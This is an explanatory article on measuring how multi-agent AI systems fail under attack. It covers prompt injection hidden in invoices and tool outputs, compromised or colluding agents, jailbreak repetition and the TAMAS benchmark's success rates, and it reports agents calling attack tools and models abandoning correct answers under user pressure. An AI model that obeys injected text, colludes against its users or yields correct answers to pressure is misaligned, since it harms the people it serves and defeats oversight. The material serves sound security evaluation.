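# Robustness and failure rates of multi-agent AI systems under attack

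## The systems, the attacks and what counts as a failure

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together by passing messages, files or tasks to one another. An agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, running code, sending an email or moving money. Companies have begun to connect agents because their work is already divided in this way. One agent might read incoming documents while another manages the accounts. An attacker's text can also travel through any of these connections, so researchers attack the systems to measure how often they fail and how long they withstand attack.

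In that work, the agents are the target. Attacks by AI agents on ordinary computer networks are a different subject and are measured differently, even when they involve the same models.

### Four agents and three ways to connect them

A company might use four agents to pay its suppliers. A planner receives an employee's request ("pay this week's invoices") and divides up the work. A document reader opens the invoices and records the supplier, amount and bank account for each. A payments agent makes the transfers. A checker compares each payment with the company's purchase orders and can stop it.

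A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages or work to which others. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) represents it by listing, for each agent, the agents it may receive from and the agents it may send to. Most systems in the literature use one of three layouts. With a central coordinator, the planner assigns all the work and collects all the results, so the reader and the payments agent never exchange anything directly. In a fixed sequence, the job passes from planner to reader to checker to payments agent, and no agent chooses the route. With free hand-off, the agent holding the job chooses which agent gets it next, so the reader might send a routine invoice straight to the payments agent and only an odd one to the checker.

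*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, tested systems in which agents work in sequence, hand tasks off to one another or take direction from a manager agent. All three patterns are now ordinary products. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes them as ready-made options, along with two others in which agents work in parallel or share a group chat.

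The order in which agents take turns and the messages each agent can read are separate settings. This distinction matters for security, but the names of the layouts hide it. In the free hand-off version that Kavathekar and colleagues used, all agents share one message history. If the reader agent copies a sentence out of an invoice, the payments agent can read it too, regardless of whose turn it is. With a coordinator that forwards only its own summaries, the sentence would reach the payments agent only if the coordinator included it in a summary.

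### Where the attacker stands

Most of the attacks rely on prompt injection, which places text in an agent's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A language model receives both as one stream of text. If an invoice contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model cannot reliably tell that the sentence is part of the invoice and not an instruction to follow.

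An attacker who can write to the planner can put that text in the user's request. An attacker can also put it in outside content, such as an invoice, a web page, a database record or the description that comes with a third-party tool. This second route doesn't require logging in to anything, but the attacker has to wait for the reader to open the content.

A compromised agent works for the attacker from inside the team. Kavathekar and colleagues create such agents by rewriting their system prompts, the standing instructions that give an agent its role. Outside the laboratory, an agent could also be compromised by a hidden backdoor in its model or by an earlier injection. The last targets are the message channel and memory that the agents share. He and colleagues note that an attacker may intercept messages when agents run on different servers, and that most frameworks let agents act on messages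 without verifying them. They leave memory out of their analysis because its design varies so much between systems. This is a real gap, since a false bank account number in shared memory could go unused for weeks and then misdirect a payment in a job the attacker never touched.

Some of these positions are much harder for an attacker to reach than others. Anyone can send a company an invoice, but rewriting the checker's system prompt takes inside access or a successful break-in. So a success rate means little without its threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access in the test. The attacker in *TAMAS* knows each agent's role and tools but not the inner workings of the models. He et al. distinguish black-box attackers, who see what an ordinary user sees, white-box attackers, who see everything, and grey-box attackers, who have worked out part of the design, such as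 which agents report to which.

A single study can also mix threat models. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Their attacker controls content that the agents process but does not control any agent, yet some of their attacks between agents start from an agent that is already compromised. The 31% success rate they report for attacks between agents therefore seems to be the chance that a second step succeeds once a first has. An outside attacker would need both steps to succeed. If the first step is an injection through tool outputs, for which they report a 43% success rate, and the two steps are independent, the full attack would succeed about 13% of the time.

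### Which outcomes count

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice to make the payments agent send money to the attacker's account. If the agent sends the money, the attacker has reached the goal. If the agents get confused and pay nobody, the attack has spoiled the ordinary task, but the attacker gains no money. The checker agent may refuse, which is the right result if the other invoices still go through. If the whole batch stops, though, the attacker has a fairly easy way to block a company's payments. The reader agent may get an invoice date wrong in a way that changes nothing, a harmless error that could also happen without an attack. Or the planner may reply to the injected text with an opinion about football, which breaks the company's rule against off-topic answers but does no other harm.

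Reports use "failure" for several different outcomes, and the choice of outcome can move a failure rate from one end of the scale to the other. Kavathekar and colleagues sort responses into four outcomes: immediate refusal, delayed refusal, an unsuccessful attempt at the harmful task, and a successful attack. In one test, two or more agents colluded against a team built on GPT-4 under a central coordinator. The attack succeeded in 4% of cases. In the other 96%, the system attempted the harmful task but did not complete it. Because it never refused, the failure rate is 4% if failure means a completed attack and 100% if it means the absence of a refusal. The researchers note that in several collusion cases one agent finished its half of the malicious task while its partner did not, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of safety.

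The same benchmark also includes agents that deliberately contradict each other, and in those cases an unfinished ordinary task can count as a successful attack. That is fair if the aim was disruption, but it means that a single column of success rates mixes theft with delay. Paul and Nandy instead count any action outside an agent's permitted scope, which is closer to a measure of policy breaches than of harm.

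Counts of policy breaches deserve particular suspicion because they depend on how sensible the policy is and how well the test items fit it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined success rates for jailbreaks, attacks that get a single chat model to answer requests it should refuse. One published test set contained ten "harmful" requests about political activities. On inspection, answering one of them would clearly have violated the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Answering the two harmless requests still raised a model's measured failure rate.

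A success rate gives minor and serious attacks equal weight, even when it counts only genuine attacks. CAISI's average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%. The tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average doesn't show how often either of these attacks succeeded.

Counts of spoiled tasks and harmless errors also need a no-attack baseline, which is how often the same system fails its ordinary tasks when nobody attacks it. If the four agents mishandle 12% of invoices in a normal week and 15% in a week of attacks, the attacks account for about three percentage points. The baseline also exposes systems that look safe because they do very little, such as an agent team that avoids all fraud by declining every invoice. Kavathekar and colleagues run 100 harmless tasks alongside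 their 300 attacks for this reason.

Somebody also has to decide, case by case, which outcome occurred, and for large tests that somebody is usually another language model. Its mistakes do not cancel out. Write *a* for the true success rate, *t* for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then

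*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's errors raise one system's measured rate to 60% and lower the other's to 46%, so the second appears safer. The problem gets worse when attacks rarely succeed. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes would report a rate of nearly 6%, and most of the attacks it counted would have failed. A tester can avoid this problem for stolen money by checking the bank account, but there is no equivalent check for "harmful advice".

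### The denominator

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, under a stated definition of success. People disagree about what to count in the denominator.

In a hypothetical test, five companies each run their own version of the four-agent system. A tester picks 20 invoice tasks at each company and attacks each task ten times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Fifty attempts send money to the wrong account. Those 50 attempts were made on 15 of the 100 tasks, at four of the five companies.

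| Unit counted | Failures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Tasks | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Whole systems | 4 | 5 | 80% |

All three rates are correct and come from the same log. The first suits an engineer who wants to compare two filters. The last is closer to what a board of directors means when it asks whether a system is secure, but it depends heavily on the attack budget, since each system had to survive 200 attempts to count as secure. Repetition alone can raise the success rate. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%.

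The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that in the jailbreak literature it normally means the share of attack goals met, where "met" sometimes means on a single try and sometimes on at least one of several hundred. This measure belongs in the task row of the table, although it shares its name with the attempt row.

Paul and Nandy report three very different failure rates for one system. They found 67% of agents vulnerable, meaning that four of the six went outside their permitted scope at least once. Injection through tool outputs worked in 43% of attempts. Over all 14 kinds of attack, with 50 attempts each, the rate was 31.2%. Counting whole systems would have given one failure out of one system. Two choices raise the per-attempt rates. The researchers reworded attacks that failed in early rounds, so the 50 attempts of each kind underrepresent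 unsuccessful attacks. They also ran everything on three models from 2024 and reported whichever rate was highest, so the 31.2% may not be the rate for any single system.

Harmless errors can also affect the attack success rate by changing how many attempts are counted. If an agent crashes or produces gibberish, the tester can count the attempt as a failed attack or exclude it, and excluding it raises the rate. He and colleagues note that InjecAgent, a benchmark for single agents, has two versions of its success rate, one of which accounts for whether the agent's output was valid. They want testers to take the same care when deciding whether to score each agent or the whole system, a choice that arises only with multi-agent systems.

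### From the agents to the system

The system's failure rate would be easy to calculate if each of the four agents failed as often in the system as it does when tested alone. Suppose the reader passes on a forged account number in 20% of attacks, and the checker, tested alone on forged payments, lets 10% through. Multiplying the two rates, the system would lose money in 2% of attacks.

The multiplication assumes that the two agents' mistakes are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Three of the six failure modes they describe directly affect this calculation. First, agents built on the same model tend to go wrong on the same inputs,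 so a forgery that fools the reader is more likely than average to fool the checker. If everything the checker misses also fools the reader, the system fails in 10% of attacks. Second, errors cascade because agents usually accept what other agents give them. A checker that works from the reader's summary and never opens the purchase order may approve all of the 20% of forgeries that fool the reader. Third, agents drift toward agreement, so a checker that can see two earlier approvals is somewhat more likely to add a third.

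Testing each agent alone misses some failures. The payments agent never opens invoices, so its failure rate against poisoned invoices is zero when it is tested alone. Once it is connected to the reader agent, that agent's messages can carry the attacker's words to it.

Adding agents can also reduce errors. Reid and colleagues concede in a footnote that voting or averaging may correct individual mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10% of forgeries, independently of one another, and decide by majority, together they would miss only 2.8%. If all three use the same model and prompt, that figure could rise close to 10%. A system's failure rate can therefore be higher or lower than its members' rates, and the only way to find out which is to test the connected system.

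The Gradient Institute's report cannot show how large the gap usually is, because it excludes adversarial scenarios and its cases are invented. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 and triggers a chain of needless orders. The report also assumes that one organisation controls every agent. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, drop that assumption. They argue that an agent that is harmless by itself may leak secrets or break its owner's policy once an untrusted outside agent starts sending it messages. If a supplier's billing agent writes directly to the company's document reader, the payment system's failure rate depends in part on an agent the company does not own and may have no right to test.

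## How a failure rate becomes a time to failure

A company can't work out how long its payment agents will withstand attack from a 5% attack success rate alone. The time also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes and whether the chance of success changes along the way. Engineers developed the methods for measuring time to failure when they faced the same problem with machines.

### The attacker's effort as a clock

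Reliability engineers describe a machine by its chance of running for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed describing security the same way, with a breach in place of a failure. The official ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", graded a system's built-in safeguards. A higher grade did not guarantee fewer breaches, and nobody could use it to calculate how a system would behave under attack.

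Hours are a poor clock for this purpose, because a weak system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues suggested using the attacker's effort instead. Effort can include money, working time and skill, and it covers preparation that never touches the target, such as practising on a similar system. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance of surviving an attack of size *e* is

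*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*).

The hazard is *h*(*e*) = *f*(*e*) / *R*(*e*), where *f* is the probability density of *E*. It is the chance that the next small unit of effort causes a breach, given that none has happened so far.

An owner who wants to estimate the time to failure in months needs to know how well the system resists a given amount of effort and how much effort attackers will spend on it each month. That monthly effort depends heavily on exposure, which is how often a deployed system is attacked. Laboratory tests of the system cannot measure exposure.

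Littlewood and colleagues did not know whether the hazard would rise or fall as effort mounted. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make it fall, but they also learn from failed attempts, which would make it rise. For example, an attacker who guesses among 1,000 possible passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 wrong guesses. If the two tendencies cancelled out, the hazard would be constant. The researchers also suggested that some systems might withstand unlimited effort, in which case *R*(*e*) would never reach zero.

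They wanted experiments to settle these questions, and some of them helped to run a pilot in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, in which students attacked 22 university workstations that other people were using for ordinary work. The attackers had normal user accounts, so the test gave little evidence about outsiders. The researchers chose students of similar ability because they had no good way to include skill in their measure of effort. That difficulty remains in tests of AI systems, where a hundred attempts by an expert and a hundred by a novice are plotted at the same point on the horizontal axis.

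Later student attacks on a distributed computer system gave a more definite result. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) divided the intrusion process into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed while they are learning about the system. They succeed much more often when they move on to standard attacks. Once those run out, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase mostly to luck.

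In the middle phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which implies a constant hazard. An attacker who has gone five hours without a breach can then expect to wait as long for the next one as an attacker who has just had one. A single rate therefore describes the whole phase, but not a whole campaign, in which the hazard would start low, rise and fall again. The pattern is also weak evidence about the time to a first breach, because it comes from the gaps between breaches by attackers who were already familiar with the system.

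Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) used records of detected intrusions on more than 260,000 computers. A Pareto distribution fitted the time to first intrusion significantly better than an exponential one. The hazard of a Pareto distribution is a constant divided by the time elapsed, so a computer that has gone 200 days without an intrusion faces half the hazard of one that has gone 100 days.

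Holm's result and the students' can both be right. The students deliberately attacked one system, while Holm's computers differed in their weaknesses, their users and the attention they attracted. The hazard can fall in such a mixed group without any computer becoming safer with age.

### From attempts to a survival curve

Tests of AI systems usually count attempts, so their clock moves in whole steps. Write *T* for the number of the attempt at which a system first fails. The hazard at attempt *t* is

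*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*),

the chance of failing on that attempt after surviving all the earlier ones. The chance of surviving the first *t* attempts is

*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Plotting *S*(*t*) against *t* gives the survival curve. If the hazard is 10% on the first attempt and 5% on each of the next two, 81% of systems survive all three (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95). The median time to failure is the time at which the curve drops to 50%.

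With a constant hazard *p* and independent attempts, the share of systems that have failed after *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a company's four payment agents send money to the wrong account for 2% of poisoned invoices (*p* = 0.02), and a tester attacks many identical copies of the system. About half the copies will have failed after 34 attempts, and 87% after 100. The mean time to failure is 1/*p*, or 50 attempts. It is higher than the median because a few copies last a very long time, so anyone reporting an "average time to failure" should specify whether it is the mean or the median.

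Converting attempts into hours requires knowing how fast the attacker makes them. At one invoice a day the median time to failure is 34 days, and at one a minute it is 34 minutes, though the system is equally resistant in both cases. A figure like the sixteen-minute median from scans of company AI systems therefore reflects the scanner's pace as well as the weakness of the targets.

Under a constant hazard, it also makes no difference how many people share the work. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that if attackers act independently, only their total effort matters, so a hundred small attacks are as dangerous as one attack of their combined size. They doubted that real attackers are so independent. For example, if ten people all start with the same well-known trick, they use ten times the effort to test one idea.

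Shared memory can also make attempts dependent on each other. If one attempt leaves false data there, the next one targets a system that is already partly compromised, and the hazard could rise with every attempt. A tester can keep attempts independent by wiping the memory between them, but the measured failure rate then applies to a freshly started system and may be too low for one that has been running for months.

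### Trials that end without a failure

Most tests stop before every system has failed, because the tester runs out of money or reaches the planned limit on attempts. When a trial ends without a failure, statisticians call it censored, which means we know only that the time to failure is longer than the trial lasted.

In a hypothetical test, ten copies of the payment system each have a budget of 30 attempts. One copy fails at attempt 3, two fail at attempt 8 and one fails at attempt 20. Testing stops on two others after attempt 10 because the tester's access expires. The remaining four reach attempt 30 without failing.

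Dropping the six censored trials would give a median time to failure of 8 attempts, which makes no sense for a group in which most copies never failed. Counting all six as survivors would put survival to attempt 30 at 60%, although the tester watched two of them for only ten attempts. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, counts each trial only for as long as it lasted. At each attempt *u*, it divides the number of copies that fail, *d*(*u*), by the number that were still being tested and had not failed just before that attempt, *n*(*u*). The estimated survival to attempt *t* is the product of 1 − *d*(*u*)/*n*(*u*) over all attempts up to *t*.

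| Attempt | Copies still under test | Failures | Share surviving this attempt | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |

The two trials that ended early count in the denominator at attempts 3 and 8 but not at attempt 20. Estimated survival to attempt 30 is 56%, so the median can only be given as more than 30 attempts. Such a curve is usually least certain at its right-hand end. Here a single failure among five copies lowered the estimate by 14 percentage points.

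The method assumes that trials cut short were stopped for reasons unrelated to how close they were to failing. Expired access is probably such a reason. If the company had halted those two trials because the checker agent had started to approve odd payments, the remaining copies would be the ones less likely to fail soon, and the estimated time to failure would be too high.

When every surviving trial stops at the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of trials that have not failed by each step. It contains no information about what happens beyond that limit.

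Some published measures leave out unbroken cases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, uses queries to first success. If *k* of *M* stored attempts on a request succeeded, the expected position of the first success in a random order is (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1). For two successes in 100 attempts, that is about 34. The study then takes the median over requests with at least one success. This is a reasonable measure of how fast breakable cases break, but it can mislead on its own. A defence that made the slowest-breaking requests completely safe would remove them from the calculation, and the median would fall.

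### When some systems are easier to break than others

The 2% example assumed that every copy had the same weakness. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds 4% of the time against half the copies and never against the other half. The average success rate on a first attempt is still 2%, but the survival curve is very different.

| Attempts made | Failed, if all have a 2% rate | Failed, if half have 4% and half 0% | Hazard at the next attempt in the mixed group |
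|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 1.6% |
| 34 | 50% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 0.07% |

In the mixed group, the pooled hazard falls by a factor of almost thirty over 100 attempts, even though no system changes. Vulnerable systems fail and drop out, so systems that this attack can't break make up a growing share of those left. Someone who saw only the pooled curve might conclude that the systems were learning to defend themselves or that the attacker was running out of ideas.

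Assuming that all systems are equally vulnerable also leads to errors in extrapolation. A tester who saw 49% of systems fail within 100 attempts and made this assumption would predict that 97% would fail within 500, but the correct figure for the mixed group is 50%. Under the same assumption, a tester who attacked each system once and found a 2% failure rate would expect 87% to fail within 100 attempts, rather than 49%.

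A tester cannot distinguish the two groups with one attempt per system, but can do so with repeated attempts, resetting the system after each success. With 50 attempts on each of 100 systems, both groups would produce about 100 successes. About 36 systems would have no successes if all the systems were alike, compared with about 56 in the mixed group.

CAISI's five agent-hijacking tasks seem to have been unequal in this way. If every try on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the single-try average, the chance of all 25 tries on a task failing would have been less than one in a billion. But the average success rate after 25 tries was only 80%. Some of the tasks must have been much harder than average, or the repeated tries were not independent.

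Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in a larger set of results, from repeated jailbreak attempts on four language models with 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for a constant hazard predicts. When they averaged over all the requests for a model, the decline was usually much slower and followed a power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is roughly proportional to *k*^(−*b*). Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if *b* is 1, and four times as many if *b* is 0.5.

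The slow decline comes from the hardest requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the density of requests with single-attempt success rate *p* behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. In the simplest case, rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, which gives *b* = 1. Suppose systems' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 4%, so the average is again 2%. Then 24% of systems are unbroken after 100 attempts and 12% after 200. If every system had a rate of exactly 2%, the unbroken share would be 13% after 100 attempts and under 2% after 200.

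Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, did not follow a power law. Attackers broke it on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

Forecasts beyond the tested number of attempts depend on the systems that the test reveals least about. After 1,000 attempts, a system that fails once in 100,000 looks the same as one that never fails. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to the failure rates of all the systems, and use the number that never failed in testing to estimate how many have rates too low to detect. On artificial data with a known answer, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. But it still relies on a guess about the shape of the distribution near zero.

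*Escaping Alignment* (2026) instead assumes that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, and finds that the measured success rate does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve changes to a faster, exponential form at very large numbers of attempts. The paper suggests that the limited size of the data sets could explain this. That is plausible, because any finite test set has a hardest breakable item, and once only that item is left, the curve must fall at that item's constant rate.

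Mixing could explain Holm's result too. If each computer has a constant hazard, and those hazards vary across computers according to a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities), the time to first intrusion for the whole group follows a form of the Pareto distribution exactly. A pooled curve alone cannot show whether this happened or whether individual computers became harder to break into. The difference matters to a security team because, if the hazard falls because the weak systems have already failed, a system that has survived for a year has probably been strong all along, but a newly installed one may be weak.

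### What a test without failures can show

If a tester attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds, the measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successful attacks is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is just under 1%. At any higher rate, the chance would be less than 5%, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* attempts with no successes, the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

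A system with an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate per attempt could still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 100 attacks. The tester would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a failure to bring the upper limit on that chance down to about 5%.

The rule also depends on what the 300 trials were. If the tester made 30 attempts on each of ten companies' systems, the sample includes only ten companies. Even if 30 attempts were always enough to break a vulnerable system, finding no failures at those ten would still be consistent with up to about 26% of such companies being vulnerable.

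Repeating the same attack adds even less. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a case from its own tests in which 100 attempts on each request barely differed. The text of the attack stayed the same, and the target model's settings made it answer almost identically every time. The only variation came from small effects of how the computer grouped requests for processing. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A value near 1 suggests that the attempts varied, and the paper's main tests scored between 0.97 and 1. If 300 attempts consist of ten different attacks, each repeated thirty times with the same result, the rule of three should use ten as the number of attempts.

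It also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester sampled. An attacker who studies the first 300 failures and writes a new kind of attack is drawing from a different population, for which the tester has no trials.

### Survival analysis of language models

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies these methods to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times by expressing doubt, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. The event was the model's first answer that no longer agreed with its original one. Conversations that stayed correct through all eight rounds counted as censored.

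Several statistical models sorted the conversations into risk groups. Median survival in the high-risk group was between 4.1 and 4.6 rounds, depending on the model. In the low-risk group it was 7.8 rounds or more. The low-risk figures are minimums because of the eight-round limit, so the true gap could be much wider.

In this study, the event is a changed answer by a single model. No agent passed a message to another, no one stole anything, and most of the "attacks" were ordinary messages that an annoyed student might type. The figure of four rounds to a changed answer is therefore no basis for estimating how many poisoned invoices a team of payment agents can withstand. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method and some of its pitfalls.

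One of those traps concerns the hazard's shape. The Cox model, the most common tool for comparing hazards, usually assumes that a given factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every point in time. Li and colleagues found that this assumption failed for abrupt changes of wording between one user message and the next, which raised the risk sharply but by different amounts in different rounds. Models that let the hazard speed up over the conversation had roughly half the error of the Cox models in predicting survival. One of them uses the Weibull distribution, whose hazard is proportional to *t*^(*c* − 1). The hazard is constant when *c* is 1, rises when *c* is larger and falls when it is smaller. Littlewood and colleagues could only list these possibilities, but estimating *c* from data can show which one holds.

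Li and colleagues define high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, meaning the total change in wording from message to message. Elsewhere they report that cumulative drift protects against failure, which is hard to reconcile with this definition. The protective effect may also be partly an artefact, since the total grows with every round and so tends to be larger in conversations that last longer. Survival would then be causing the drift, and a statistical model that uses one total per conversation could easily make it look as if drift caused survival.

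The researchers also used the survival curve to build a warning system. If a conversation has reached round *t* without failing, its chance of failing within the next two rounds is 1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*), and the system raises an alert when this chance passes a threshold. In a test on 140 conversations, it warned of 76% of the failures in advance and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. The researchers calculated the alerts from finished conversations, so it is unknown whether acting on an alert would have prevented a failure.

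Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded the timing of failures in a much larger set of runs with no attacker. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, which counted as failure, or wait for a larger reward at the end. Of 84,540 runs, 82% reached the end and were censored there. About 6.2% failed at the first step. The average hazard over the other 19 steps was about 0.7% per step, so the pooled survival curve drops steeply at the first step and then flattens.

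That curve describes hardly any of the agents well. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and two had a second peak of failures late in the run. Of the 13,780 classified failures, one model accounted for 4,545 and another for only 15. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failing at a given step by more than eight. Part of the early drop in the pooled hazard must come from failure-prone combinations of model and instruction leaving the group, as the vulnerable systems did in the 4% example. Letting agents see what others had recently done, the only feature that made this a multi-agent test, had almost no effect on the hazard.

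A third survival analysis uses an actual safety failure as its event. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how soon single agents with software tools would help a malicious user with a harmful task. They used 44 tasks, each worded four ways. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, each lasting up to ten turns, and stopped at the first success. They censored trials in which all ten strategies failed.

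Two agents can reach the same final failure rate at very different speeds, so Talokar and colleagues take the share of trials that have failed so far after each of ten strategies and add up the ten shares. If half the trials fail on the first strategy and the rest never fail, the total is 5. If that half fails on the tenth instead, the total is 0.5. Unlike a median, this total can be calculated even when most trials are censored, but it depends on the maximum number of strategies, so totals from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

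Comparing hazards within each task also handles unequal difficulty better than a pooled curve does. When testing whether the language of an attack matters, it avoids comparing an easy task in one language with a hard task in another. The result is a hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference from English. For Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had a ratio between 0.44 and 0.74 at 95% confidence, so each strategy was less likely to succeed than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had a ratio between 1.18 and 2.08. The same method would also work for comparing multi-agent topologies, with each attack tried on every topology.

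Counting each strategy as one step is only a rough measure of the attacker's effort. A strategy that works in its first turn counts the same as one that needs all ten, although the longer one could take ten times as much effort.

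## Benchmarks that replay a fixed set of attacks

In a fixed benchmark, researchers choose the agents, tools, tasks, attacks and scoring rules in advance, then run the same attacks against each system. The outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. This makes it easy to compare many models and topologies, but it doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

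### How *TAMAS* works

To build *TAMAS*, Kavathekar and colleagues designed a team of four agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance checks. For each team, they wrote 20 harmless tasks and ten cases for each of six attack types, for a total of 100 harmless tasks and 300 attack cases. Each attack case starts from an ordinary job that needs at least two or three of the agents.

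Direct injection adds the attacker's instruction to the user's request. Impersonation adds a false claim of authority to the request. Indirect injection hides the instruction in the output of a tool. The other three types rewrite agents' system prompts to create one "Byzantine" agent that returns false or useless results, two agents that collude, or two that contradict each other.

The agents have 211 simulated tools between them. A tool for posting to social media, for instance, only returns a sentence saying that the post went out. Some of the tools are attack tools, which the researchers added so that an agent could do the harmful thing the attacker wants. An injection succeeds if an agent calls the attack tool.

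The researchers ran ten models in three arrangements from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agent teams. Magentic-One has a central coordinator, Round Robin runs the agents in a fixed sequence, and Swarm lets them hand off work freely. The researchers also ran seven of the models in CrewAI, a rival framework, using one central and one sequential arrangement. They classified each run as one of the four outcomes described earlier, numbered as in an older scheme called ARIA: immediate refusal (ARIA-1), delayed refusal (ARIA-2), a failed attempt (ARIA-3) or a successful attack (ARIA-4).

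Averaging the published ARIA-4 rates over the models gives the following picture.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm | CrewAI central | CrewAI sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% | 60% | 52% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% | 67% | 61% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% | 35% | 43% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% | 21% | 33% |
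| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% | 12% | 8% |

Attacks through the user's request worked most of the time in every arrangement. The arrangement mattered more for indirect injection, which with GPT-4o succeeded in 8% of cases under Magentic-One, 38% in Swarm and 50% in Round Robin. One plausible reason is that Magentic-One's coordinator assigns every step, so an instruction hidden in a tool's output has to influence the coordinator before another agent acts on it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

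The low rates for collusion exclude many attacks that partly succeeded. With GPT-4o in Round Robin, both agents called their attack tools in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%.

The framework can affect refusal rates as much as the model does. Llama 3.1 8B immediately refused 98% of direct injections in CrewAI's sequential arrangement and none in any of the AutoGen arrangements. GPT-4o refused 78% in the CrewAI arrangement and 2% or less in the AutoGen ones. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the difference to CrewAI assigning tasks to agents before work starts. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek and the two Qwen models refused almost nothing in either framework.

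### One score for safety and usefulness

Kavathekar and colleagues measure their no-attack baseline on the harmless tasks. They score each task by the share of required tools that the agents called correctly, then average the scores. GPT-4o scored 79% with Magentic-One and 44% with Swarm.

For safety, they combine the percentages at the four outcome levels, *A*₁ to *A*₄, for each type of attack:

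safety = *A*₁ + 0.5 × *A*₂ − 0.5 × *A*₃ − *A*₄.

They rescale the result to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the six types to get *S*. With *P* for performance under no attack, the Effective Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of the two:

ERS = 2 × *S* × *P* / (*S* + *P*).

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score in Round Robin, at 54, but called only 17% of the tools that the harmless tasks required. Its ERS is 26 because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs.

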